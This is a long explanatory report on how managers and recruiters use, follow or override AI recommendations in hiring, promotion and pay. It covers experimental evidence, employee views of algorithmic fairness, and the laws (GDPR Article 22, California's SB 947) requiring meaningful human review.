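Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job that required strong maths, and decided whether to interview each candidate. The applications came from data on real people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was at maths and could check who was right. Google, by contrast, could check its promotion formula only against the committees' own decisions.

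He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, one of two imperfect AIs, or a "perfect" AI that reported the right answer. He told them how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32 applications. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and the figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

| What recruiters had | How often they followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
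|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The evidence is thin for the study's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer, but still borderline, on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, by about ten seconds, though they didn't open significantly more sections of the CVs.

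Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would show up again in a repeat experiment, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording might have affected them more than the percentages did.

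Collins also thinks the recruiters with the better AI intervened too much. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

The override arithmetic from the previous section shows how recruiters with the better AI lost those points. They overrode it on about 26 of every 100 applications. To lose more than ten points that way, they must have been right in roughly 8 of the 26 and wrong in roughly 18. Overriding at random would have made them right in only about 4, so they had some idea of when the AI was wrong, but they needed 13 to break even. This calculation is rough, and it also implies that recruiters with the weaker AI caught nearly all its mistakes, which seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

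"Falling asleep" therefore describes only part of what happened, because recruiters also overruled the AI. Those with the better AI spent less than 20 seconds on an application but still rejected a quarter of the AI's advice. Those with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, and had seen this in the practice rounds. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and were wrong every time. Experienced recruiters gained 11 points from the perfect AI and inexperienced ones gained 17, apparently because the experienced recruiters trusted their own judgment more.

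The experiment is a hard test of the case for letting Helen decide, but not a very fair one. The recruiters had never met the candidates and were judging a single skill that a test had already measured. They had no private information about the candidates, which is the main thing Helen is supposed to add.

### When the recommendations are biased

Wilson and colleagues studied what people do when candidates are equally good and the AI favours one race. They had usable data from 528 people recruited online in the United States, who were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Participants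 who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants who saw no AI advice favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. The figure was 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the two white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the others. With a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, participants favoured white candidates 75% or 25% of the time, depending on the direction of the bias. These rates almost exactly matched the AI's own.

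Participants who thought little of the AI's recommendations could still be swayed by them. Among those who called the recommendations poor, support for white candidates in high-status jobs dropped by about 45 points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them barely changed their choices when the AI's bias fitted common racial stereotypes, but their choices shifted by 49 points when the bias went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it.

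These results are not as bad for human judgement as they look. The candidates were equally qualified, so nobody had to pass over a better one to follow the AI, and it's reasonable to let advice break a tie. Participants also chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the trials, which the researchers then left out, so some seem to have paid little attention. But advice that always favours the same group when candidates are tied could still keep many good people out of jobs, and no single manager would see the pattern.

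Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have resisted a biased list better. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 of these searches and found that recruiters skipped the list in 37% of them.

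Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as a woman's chance of being chosen divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top picks, 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and searched for themselves, and 0.854 for recruiters who used it. Those who used the list contacted a more balanced group from it than its top picks (0.791), and a more balanced group still from their own searches afterwards (0.876). Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results, so the recruiters didn't achieve this balance simply by counting women.

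Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. The recruiters clearly didn't just copy the AI, but it's much less clear that seeing its list made them fairer. Recruiters decided whether to use the list partly by how difficult a job looked and which industry it was in, so jobs weren't assigned at random. The AI's top picks were also more balanced on the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.710) than on all jobs, which implies a figure of about 0.68 where they skipped it. So the jobs probably differed, and this could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The paper gives that gap as 0.063 in one place, although its averages differ by only 0.041. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

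The measure compares women with all the women in the database, qualified or not, so it doesn't show whether recruiters contacted the right people. Still, unlike the American participants, the Danish recruiters could find somebody else if they didn't like the list.

### When AI gathers the evidence

The AI in these studies recommended whom to choose. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an AI voice agent instead interviewed applicants, and human recruiters decided whom to hire. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers partnered with PSG Global Solutions, the recruitment firm that owns the AI agent.

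Researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI interview, a human interview or a choice between them. In every case, a recruiter then evaluated the interview along with a standardised test. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to worse results.

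These percentages compare all applicants, including those who never got an offer. The numbers who started work and who stayed a month rose by almost the same amount, so people hired after an AI interview must have been about as likely to last a month as other hires. A month is too short to tell whether they were good at the job.

In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel call AI agents of this kind "information-collection technologies". The AI gives no recommendation, so a recruiter who reads its interview can't anchor on one, copy it to save effort, or be blamed for departing from it. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by humans, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They may have judged more carefully or just had more to read.

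Kuncel and colleagues recommend almost the reverse, with people gathering the evidence and a rule combining it. An employer could combine the two ideas by letting AI conduct the interviews and then applying a rule to the results. Jabarian and Henkel didn't compare their recruiters with such a rule, so their experiment doesn't show that the final decision should stay with people. An AI interviewer can also influence the decision through the questions it asks, even if it doesn't recommend anyone.

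Many products combine the two roles. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested an AI that interviews applicants for technical jobs and then sends recruiters a report with a rating for each skill and an overall score out of 100. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing who had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

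The difference is promising but uncertain. The estimate is 17.5 points, but a true difference of anywhere from about 1 to 34 points would fit the data. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior job, gave an estimate of 20 points that could still be due to chance. Two of the paper's four authors work for micro1, the company behind the platform.

Recruiters could open the full transcript and video of each interview, but typically didn't. They relied on the AI's summary and still seem to have chosen better finalists, so trusting a report without checking it can work when the report is good. An independent expert who scored 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of its judgements about whether a candidate had shown any skill in an area. But if a report is wrong about one person, a recruiter who reads only the score won't find out. Helen would be in the same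 position if a language model summarised Irene's year and she never opened the claim files.

### Are people and AI better together?

A manager and an AI system working together may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments on many kinds of task. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better.

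The result depended on whether the person or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who know a subject well seem to be better at telling when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. People and AI together also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text.

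Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. They were less accurate than the better AI to begin with, and they made its answers worse. If Helen is worse than the system at predicting who will make a good senior, seeing its score will probably improve her decisions, but the insurer would get even better results by following the score without her. If she is better at predicting this than the system, the insurer has good reason to let her use the score and make the decision.

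The meta-analysis can't show which of these describes Helen. In many of the experiments, people and AI work from mostly the same evidence, whereas she has watched Irene train the newcomers. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved since then, so some combinations that used to help may now do harm.

There is no equivalent average for hiring. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review updated to September 2026, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and decided against combining their results because the studies measure such different things. They also report that none of the 40 establishes that AI can safely make the final employment decision, but this doesn't show that involving a manager makes the decision safer.

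### What managers say they do

Surveys are the main evidence on how managers use AI outside experiments, but their percentages are easy to misread. In the June 2025 ResumeBuilder survey mentioned earlier, a fifth of the managers who used AI for decisions about their staff often let it decide, which is roughly 12% of all managers surveyed. Of the same group, 77% said they used AI for promotions, which is about 46% of all managers surveyed.

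Even 12% would be a lot of managers, but the figure is shaky. ResumeBuilder sells help with CVs, and job seekers may be more willing to pay for it if they think AI is judging them. "Often" can also mean different things to different managers, since one may be thinking of dismissals and another of next week's rota.

Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier, 2024 survey by the same company, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They take this low figure as a sign that people are widely involved in hiring decisions. But a company would count as having human review even if a recruiter spent two seconds approving each rejection.

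Because the OECD has nothing to sell, its survey is a better guide to how common these tools are, though not to how much influence they have. The 90% of American managers who say their firm has at least one tool include those whose firms only track how fast people work.

Even a survey that asked managers directly how much recommendations influence them might not get accurate answers. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who said the recommendations didn't matter to them sometimes followed the advice as closely as everyone else. Managers can report how often they click "approve", but they may not know how they would have judged someone without the score.

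### Managers who know the person

None of these experiments put a manager in Helen's position. The participants judged strangers, often in seconds or minutes, and didn't have to work with the person they chose. Helen has three years of evidence about Irene, so a score is less likely to sway her than to sway someone who has just opened the file. She also has much more reason to get the decision right.

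Other differences could make Helen follow the score more. The freelance recruiters risked little more than part of a small bonus by disagreeing with the AI, but Helen's director may ask about every override. She may also use the system for years. Dell'Acqua's recruiters used theirs for about an hour, which is too short for most people to form a habit or lose a skill.

Helen could also be more likely to reject good advice, because unlike a recruiter with two strangers' CVs, she may have a favourite.

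The insurer could test this by choosing at random which managers see the readiness score before they propose someone, then comparing how well the new seniors do. If 60% of promotions work out when managers don't see the score and 70% when they do, the insurer would need about 350 promotions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers fill 700 similar senior posts in a reasonable time, which may help to explain why such experiments are hard to find.

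The insurer could more easily find out whether managers who see the score stop using what they know. It could ask every manager in the experiment to write down the reasons for each proposal. If those who saw the score mentioned coaching or difficult claims much less often, they had probably stopped using some of what they knew, whether or not the people they promoted did well.

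## What a human decision is worth to the person judged

Even if Helen is no better than the system at predicting who will make a good senior, Irene may want Helen to decide. She may expect a person to understand what her year was like, or dislike the idea of software ranking her. People who want to leave decisions with managers often call what she wants empathy. Empathy covers several abilities, and Helen could use some of them without making the decision.

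### Understanding, feeling and caring

Suppose Helen is setting this year's pay, and Irene's bonus is due to fall because Irene turned down overtime. Helen notices that Irene goes quiet whenever anyone mentions weekends, guesses that something is wrong at home, and asks. She learns that Irene spends her weekends with her sick parent. Psychologists use the term "cognitive empathy" for working out what another person is thinking or going through. Here it leads Helen to a fact that isn't in the payroll data, but she still had to ask, because Irene might have disliked working on Saturdays.

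Affective empathy means feeling some of what another person feels. Suppose Helen, a manager, is deciding whether to give Tom a written warning for arriving late five times. If his embarrassment makes her uncomfortable too, she may let him finish explaining before she decides, which gives him a fairer hearing. A manager who always listened first would give him the same hearing without sharing his feelings.

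Compassion means wanting things to go well for someone and acting on it. If the insurer has to cut a job from Helen's team, she can tell the person in private, leave time for questions, and offer to ring other employers. This can matter a great deal to them, even though it doesn't change who loses their job.

Helen could do much of this without the final say. She could enter the reason for Irene's missed overtime in the system and break the news of a dismissal that resulted from a rule. But Tom gains little from explaining himself at a hearing to someone who can't affect the outcome, so Helen would need at least the power to stop the warning or send the case back.

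### Do people find algorithms less fair?

In an early experiment reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked 228 people in the United States to read about a decision that either a manager or an algorithm had made. Some decisions, such as scheduling work, seemed to need mechanical skill, and others, such as hiring, human skill. Participants found algorithms as fair as managers at the mechanical tasks but less fair at the human ones. Lee had expected them to find algorithms fairer at the human tasks because they would see less room for bias. Participants thought that algorithms lacked intuition and subjective judgement, and that being evaluated by a machine was dehumanising. They liked human decisions partly because a manager's approval can be a form of recognition.

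Two years later, Newman, Fast and Harmon tested a more specific explanation in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. They suspected that people doubt an algorithm has accurate information because they expect it to turn them into numbers and ignore the context. In five studies, participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings in three of the studies.

| Participants | Decision | Algorithm | People |
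|---|---|---|---|
| 199 working adults, online | Promoting or laying off half a company's staff | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| 1,654 employees of a private university | Promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| 197 students | A yearly performance review | 3.87 | 4.35 |

In the first study, participants thought algorithms and managers took equal account of things like hours worked, but that managers took more account of leadership, attitude and potential. They thought the algorithm considered more factors in total, about 7.5 compared with 6 for managers, but missed the most important ones.

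The university study is the most realistic of the three, because the staff knew that changes to personnel practices were coming, but it found the smallest difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 53% chance that a random person who read about a human team would give a higher rating than a random person who read about an algorithm. In the first study, the chance would be about 64%.

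The university's staff cared more about what the process considered than about who ran it. They gave an average of 3.58 to processes that looked at leadership, attitudes and potential for growth, and 3.30 to those that looked at profitability, hours and project completion. All these averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so the staff had a fairly low opinion of every option. The human alternative was a central personnel team, which would know Irene little better than an algorithm does.

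In another study, 189 people read about a company setting its annual bonuses. Letting a personnel team adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10% did little to make the process seem fair. People thought it fairer when the team made its own decisions and could consult an algorithm if it wished. This supports the principle of informing managers without instructing them, at least as a way to win employees' acceptance. Employees might also see Kuncel and colleagues' compromise, in which experts start from a rule's score and make limited adjustments, as unfair even if it is accurate.

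Explaining the criteria in more detail didn't make the algorithm seem fairer either. In the last study, 213 students prepared for a five-minute video interview that could lead to job opportunities. Some of them read exactly what the evaluator would look for, including past accomplishments, vocabulary, posture and tone of voice. These details made only a human evaluator seem fairer. Students who didn't read them saw no clear difference in fairness between the human and the algorithm. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it.

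That was in 2020, and people who have since seen a language model interpret a written record well may have changed their minds. Newman and colleagues expected that reactions might change as employers began to use algorithms routinely.

### Winners, losers and a 50p bonus

Most participants in these studies judged a process they had only read about, but those in Cui and Yasseri's (2025) *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* could win money. The researchers put 556 Americans into teams of three, and each team had four minutes to discuss a picture puzzle and agree which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. Each team had a manager, presented as either a human or an AI, who would give the best player an extra £0.50. In fact, the researchers had the winner chosen at random.

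Before the award, participants had no strong preference for a human or an AI manager. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did, even though the award was random. The experiment involved only 50p and a cartoon robber, whereas a promotion gives Tom and Irene much more reason to let the result affect their view of the process.

The same research group then ran two larger experiments with 2,505 participants in total, using only AI managers. In the first, reported in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026), the researchers told some people that the AI was a strong problem solver and others that it sometimes struggled with complex problems. The choice of winner was again random. Winning or losing had the largest effect on how fair people found the AI, although it explained only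 about 5% of the variation in their ratings. But losers also found the AI a little fairer if they had read the flattering description. An employer could apparently make its software seem fairer by praising it, without improving its decisions.

Both papers also report whether the manager's apparent gender mattered, and their results conflict. Cui and Yasseri found that losers judged female AI managers especially harshly. Han and colleagues found no such effect when they described the AI in words. When they gave it a face, people rated feminine faces as more competent and trustworthy.

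People may also prefer to get bad news from AI and good news from a human. Choi and Chao (2021) report in a conference abstract, *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, that people reacted better to AI than to a human when a decision went against them, because the AI seemed fairer. When the decision went their way, they reacted worse to AI because it seemed less sociable. Irene might then find it easier to accept losing because of a formula than because of Helen's opinion, while Tom would rather hear from Helen that he had won. However, participants in Newman and colleagues' first study thought managers were fairer whether the company was promoting people or laying them off.

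### What employees tell surveys

The best-known evidence that workers prefer algorithms comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company. In its October 2024 survey of nearly 3,500 employees, 87% thought that algorithms "could give fairer feedback than their managers right now" (Gartner, 2025). In a separate survey in June 2024, 57% said humans were more biased than AI in decisions about pay.

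The first figure comes from a question about feedback, which tells Irene how she is doing but doesn't change her salary. The question also asked what algorithms *could* do, and someone can agree that a well-designed algorithm might be fairer than her boss and still not want her employer to use one. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Raise Might Be Decided by AI* nonetheless cites the figure as evidence that employees "seem to be fine with" AI helping to set their pay.

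A later Gartner figure suggests that the wording may matter a lot. In *Bots v bosses in the performance management battle* (Tabah, 2025), a Gartner director writes that only 34% of employees agree that feedback from an algorithm *would* be fairer than feedback from their manager. If the two surveys reached similar people, at least 53% of employees think an algorithm *could* be fairer but don't agree that it would be. The surveys may also have differed in other ways, and opinion may have changed between them. Even in October 2024, the month of the 87% survey, Gartner's *HR Leaders Should Evaluate Three Foundational Building Blocks Before Implementing AI* (2024) described few employees as comfortable with AI in performance management.

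The 87% may reflect what employees think of their managers more than what they think of algorithms. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at Gartner, calls it "a damning indictment of how employees feel about managers", as People Matters reports, though she doesn't blame managers alone. According to an interview about the survey in HR Grapevine (2025), many managers get only a few hours of training in reviews and feedback, so employees feel that nobody notices their work. In a more recent survey by Gartner (2026), only 39% of employees agreed that their manager was good at giving clear feedback to help them develop.

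These surveys and Newman and colleagues' experiments can both be right. Gartner asked employees about their own managers, whose faults they know. Newman and colleagues mostly asked participants about managers or personnel teams they knew nothing about and may have imagined to be competent. Irene would probably choose Helen over an algorithm, but an employee whose manager has never looked at his work might not.

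### Can software be kind?

People often rate AI's written replies as more empathic than human ones. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' answers to 195 medical questions on a public forum with ChatGPT's answers. Health professionals, who didn't know the source of each answer, rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathic or very empathic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The chatbot's answers were also about four times as long. The doctors were replying to strangers in their spare time, and a manager with many performance reviews to write in a day may also have little time for each one.

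People value the same words less if they think software wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues report nine studies in which more than 6,000 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations. Those who believed the reply came from a person found it more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. If Helen writes to Irene, "I could see how hard this summer was", Irene may be glad partly because Helen noticed, and that reason would be gone if she learned that software had suggested the line.

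Neither project tested a decision about someone's job. A warm reply also doesn't show that its writer understood the situation. A language model could guess wrong about why Irene was away and still write her a touching note about her parent.

### Performance reviews drafted by AI

Many employees already receive feedback that AI has helped to write. In a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, cited in October 2026 by TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, a third had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, and 27% had used it to help with uncomfortable conversations. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used it to draft or revise a review, so the practice is common but not clearly growing. Both surveys presumably include managers who asked AI to tidy a paragraph as well as those who let it write everything. Larger employers also use AI to condense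 comments from colleagues. In a survey cited by Tabah, 38% of heads of talent management already did so.

Managers estimate that AI saves them an average of four hours across the review process, according to Gartner's *HR Leaders Must Evolve Pay for Performance in the Age of AI* (2026). For Helen's team of nine, that would be nearly 27 minutes per person. The software might make her reviews more humane if she spent that time talking to each of them, but each person would get less of her attention than before if the insurer gave her more people to manage instead.

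Whether AI feedback helps employees depends partly on whether they know its source. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), Siliang Tong and colleagues describe a field experiment at a company. The researchers varied whether AI or a human manager produced employees' feedback, and what employees were told about its source. AI feedback improved performance, but telling employees that it came from AI reduced performance. The reduction was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer.

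An employer that secretly uses AI for feedback deceives its staff and risks losing their trust if they find out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI at work, and found that the admission makes others trust them less. But being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to correct. If Irene's review says that she "rarely helps colleagues", she needs to know whether Helen believes this or whether a summary left out the two newcomers.

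The amount of AI help also matters. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) surveyed 1,100 professionals about workplace messages written with AI, including a supervisor's congratulations. About 83% thought the supervisor was sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot. This fits Lee's finding that people value recognition from a person. Advice on wording a settlement letter is useful to Irene whether it comes from Helen or AI, but praise for training the newcomers is worth less to her if Helen didn't think of it.

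### Empathy has favourites

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling other people's feelings is a poor guide to how we should treat them. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. We also tend to feel more for people who are close or similar to us. Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which people read about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who tried to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children who might have needed the treatment more.

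Suppose Irene and Tom are competing for one promotion. Helen knows about Irene's troubles but not Tom's, so her empathy works against him. Similarly, if she decides not to dismiss someone who cries in her office, a person she hasn't spoken to may lose their job instead.

Bloom mainly criticizes affective empathy. He accepts that understanding other people is useful, though he points out that bullies and con men are good at it too. He recommends compassion guided by reason. This leaves room to reply, on Helen's behalf, that feeling for Irene can help her decide what to investigate without determining whom she promotes.

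Suppose the insurer calculates weekly output over 50 working weeks, including weeks away. Out of sympathy for Irene, Helen checks her record and finds that she was away for five of them. Irene therefore closed 24 × 50 ÷ 45, or about 26.7, claims per week worked, which cuts Tom's lead from 7 claims a week to 4.3. Helen then asks Tom whether he was away too, and learns that he missed two weeks during a divorce. His corrected figure is 31 × 50 ÷ 48, or about 32.3, so his lead is really 5.6. Helen's empathy led her to a real fault in the data, and asking Tom as well kept her from correcting it only for Irene.

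This reply works only if Helen asks everyone. Cognitive empathy can be biased too, because it is easier to understand someone who shares your background or shows distress as you would. Helen might never think to ask about an employee who responds to a crisis by working harder. Asking the whole team a standard question, such as whether anything unusual affected their year, would help the people she would otherwise overlook.

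### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Most of these studies measured what people prefer or how they feel. The lottery winners show that these responses may reveal little about the quality of the decision, since a random choice among teammates can reward the best player only by luck. Employees also lack the information to judge some kinds of unfairness. Irene knows whether Helen listened to her, but she has never seen Tom's file, so she can't tell whether Helen made the same allowances for him.

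Sometimes people prefer a human decision-maker because they benefit at others' expense. Entrepreneur notes that AI is making pay offers more uniform, so bargaining hard is less likely to win an unusually large salary. A skilled negotiator may reasonably prefer to deal with a person, while a colleague who does the same job and never asks for more might be better off with the software, provided it doesn't pay everyone less.

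How people feel still matters, because respect is part of being treated well and a process that seems unfair to employees may drive them away. University staff in Newman and colleagues' study said they would feel slightly less committed to their employer if an algorithm made personnel decisions than if a human team did. Their average commitment was 3.63 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.80 for the human team.

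An employer therefore needs to measure both how fair employees find the process and how often it produces wrong decisions. Suppose the insurer tries two ways of deciding whether to give warnings for lateness, with 100 similar cases each. In one group, managers hold a hearing and decide. Of these employees, 75 call the process fair, and an outside reviewer finds 14 wrong decisions. In the other group, the decision follows a rule and a manager explains it. Only 60 employees call this fair, but the reviewer finds 8 wrong decisions. Before choosing, the insurer should look at the 8 wrong decisions made under the rule. If most of them involved something the employee would have mentioned at a hearing, such as a cancelled train, the insurer could hold a hearing to correct the record before applying the rule.

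## What the law requires of the human who decides

The insurer can't choose between a hearing and a rule by testing alone, because the law requires a human to take part in some decisions about staff. The older laws apply only when software decides alone, while a new Californian law also applies when an employer relies mainly on software. Under the newest European laws, the person overseeing the software must have the skill and authority to do it.

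### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An employer can automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, since an employee may not feel free to refuse. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, the employee can ask a human to intervene, give her own account and contest the result.

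Article 22 plainly covers an automatic decision to promote Tom. It probably also covers the default that applies if nobody looks at the case before noon on Friday. But if Helen reads "Promote Tom", thinks about it and agrees, the software hasn't decided alone, so Article 22 doesn't apply. An employer could try to exploit this by having someone sign whatever the software proposes.

Two court rulings in 2023 made that harder. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also worried that the applicant might otherwise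 never get an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If a software company scores Irene 74, and the insurer's managers almost never promote the person with the lower score, a court could treat the score as the decision. The company couldn't then avoid responsibility by arguing that its customers decide, which is what Workday argues in its American lawsuit. But the SCHUFA case was about credit, and a lender knows much less about an applicant than Helen knows about Irene. If Helen regularly weighs things like the disputed claims against the score, it's hard to argue that she draws strongly on it.

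The second ruling concerned drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their role had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

The insurer would have trouble defending its regional director under this ruling. She may have approved all 40 dismissals in three hours because they were all justified, but the insurer would need to show what she looked at and that she could have refused. In both cases, the judges considered who had real authority, not just formal authority. But they couldn't change the basic limit of Article 22, which no longer applies once a human has really taken part, even if she was persuaded by a bad score.

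When Article 22 applies, the employer must also explain the logic behind the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Telling someone only their own score and another person's would presumably not be enough either.

### When the employer relies mainly on software

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, applies even if a human takes part in the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, provided that the output is used to "assist or replace" human judgement and materially affects people. This would include the insurer's readiness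 score but not a plain database.

The law's main duties apply only to discipline and termination. Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to dismiss Irene for low output. Its system still counts her ten weeks of leave as working time, so it calculates her output at about 15 claims a week.

The insurer may not rely solely on that figure. If it relies "primarily" on the figure, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data that went into the output, or other relevant information such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, Irene's work, reviews by colleagues and interviews with witnesses. If the insurer can't corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the insurer may not use it to dismiss Irene, though it could still dismiss her on other evidence.

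A reviewer's conclusion can depend on which evidence they check. Irene closed 384 claims in 26 weeks, so a reviewer who checks only the sum will find the output's average of about 15 a week accurate. One who opens the weekly figures will see ten empty weeks, ask why, and conclude that the average is misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example, in which software flags an employee for chronic absence and the reviewer learns from her file that she was on protected leave. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a reviewer will need to look at evaluations, files and work product, which is good advice but more than the law requires.

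It's also unclear whether the insurer has relied "solely" on the system if the reviewer uses only the system's data. Courts will have to decide whether a human who repeats the software's reasoning adds anything.

The law requires the reviewer to be "a human", but it doesn't require training, a minimum review time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal. Crowell & Moring's *California's “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) says that rubber-stamping won't satisfy the law. This is a sensible reading, since the word "corroborate" would otherwise mean nothing, but no court has yet ruled on it. The reviewer can block use of the output by concluding that it is misleading, even if everyone above her disagrees.

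If the insurer goes ahead, it must give Irene a separate written notice in plain language when it tells her about the decision. The notice must state that the insurer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and that the insurer may not retaliate if she uses her rights. It must also name someone she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, which might reveal that it counted her leave.

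Some employees will have none of these rights, because a union contract can waive the law if it does so clearly, sets pay and working conditions, and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### How the law became narrower

Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill a year earlier. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to warn workers at least 30 days before introducing a system that affected their pay, schedules, evaluations or promotions. It also covered independent contractors and barred employers from using customer ratings as the main data for decisions about workers. Irene would have known that software scored her for promotion and what kinds of data it used. But even this bill required human review only for discipline, termination and "deactivation", which usually means locking a worker out of an app.

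In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy rules worked. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, welcomed the veto and called the bill a "sweeping approach" (CalChamber, 2025). The Chamber had objected in particular that the bill treated contractors like employees, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

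SB 947 was broader at first. An early analysis by the California Legislature shows that it still contained the ban on customer ratings. That ban was gone by June 2026, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill that covered contractors, banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about them, and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". Legislators later removed all three provisions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that they also removed the right to sue for damages and gave workers the description instead of a copy of their last 12 months of data.

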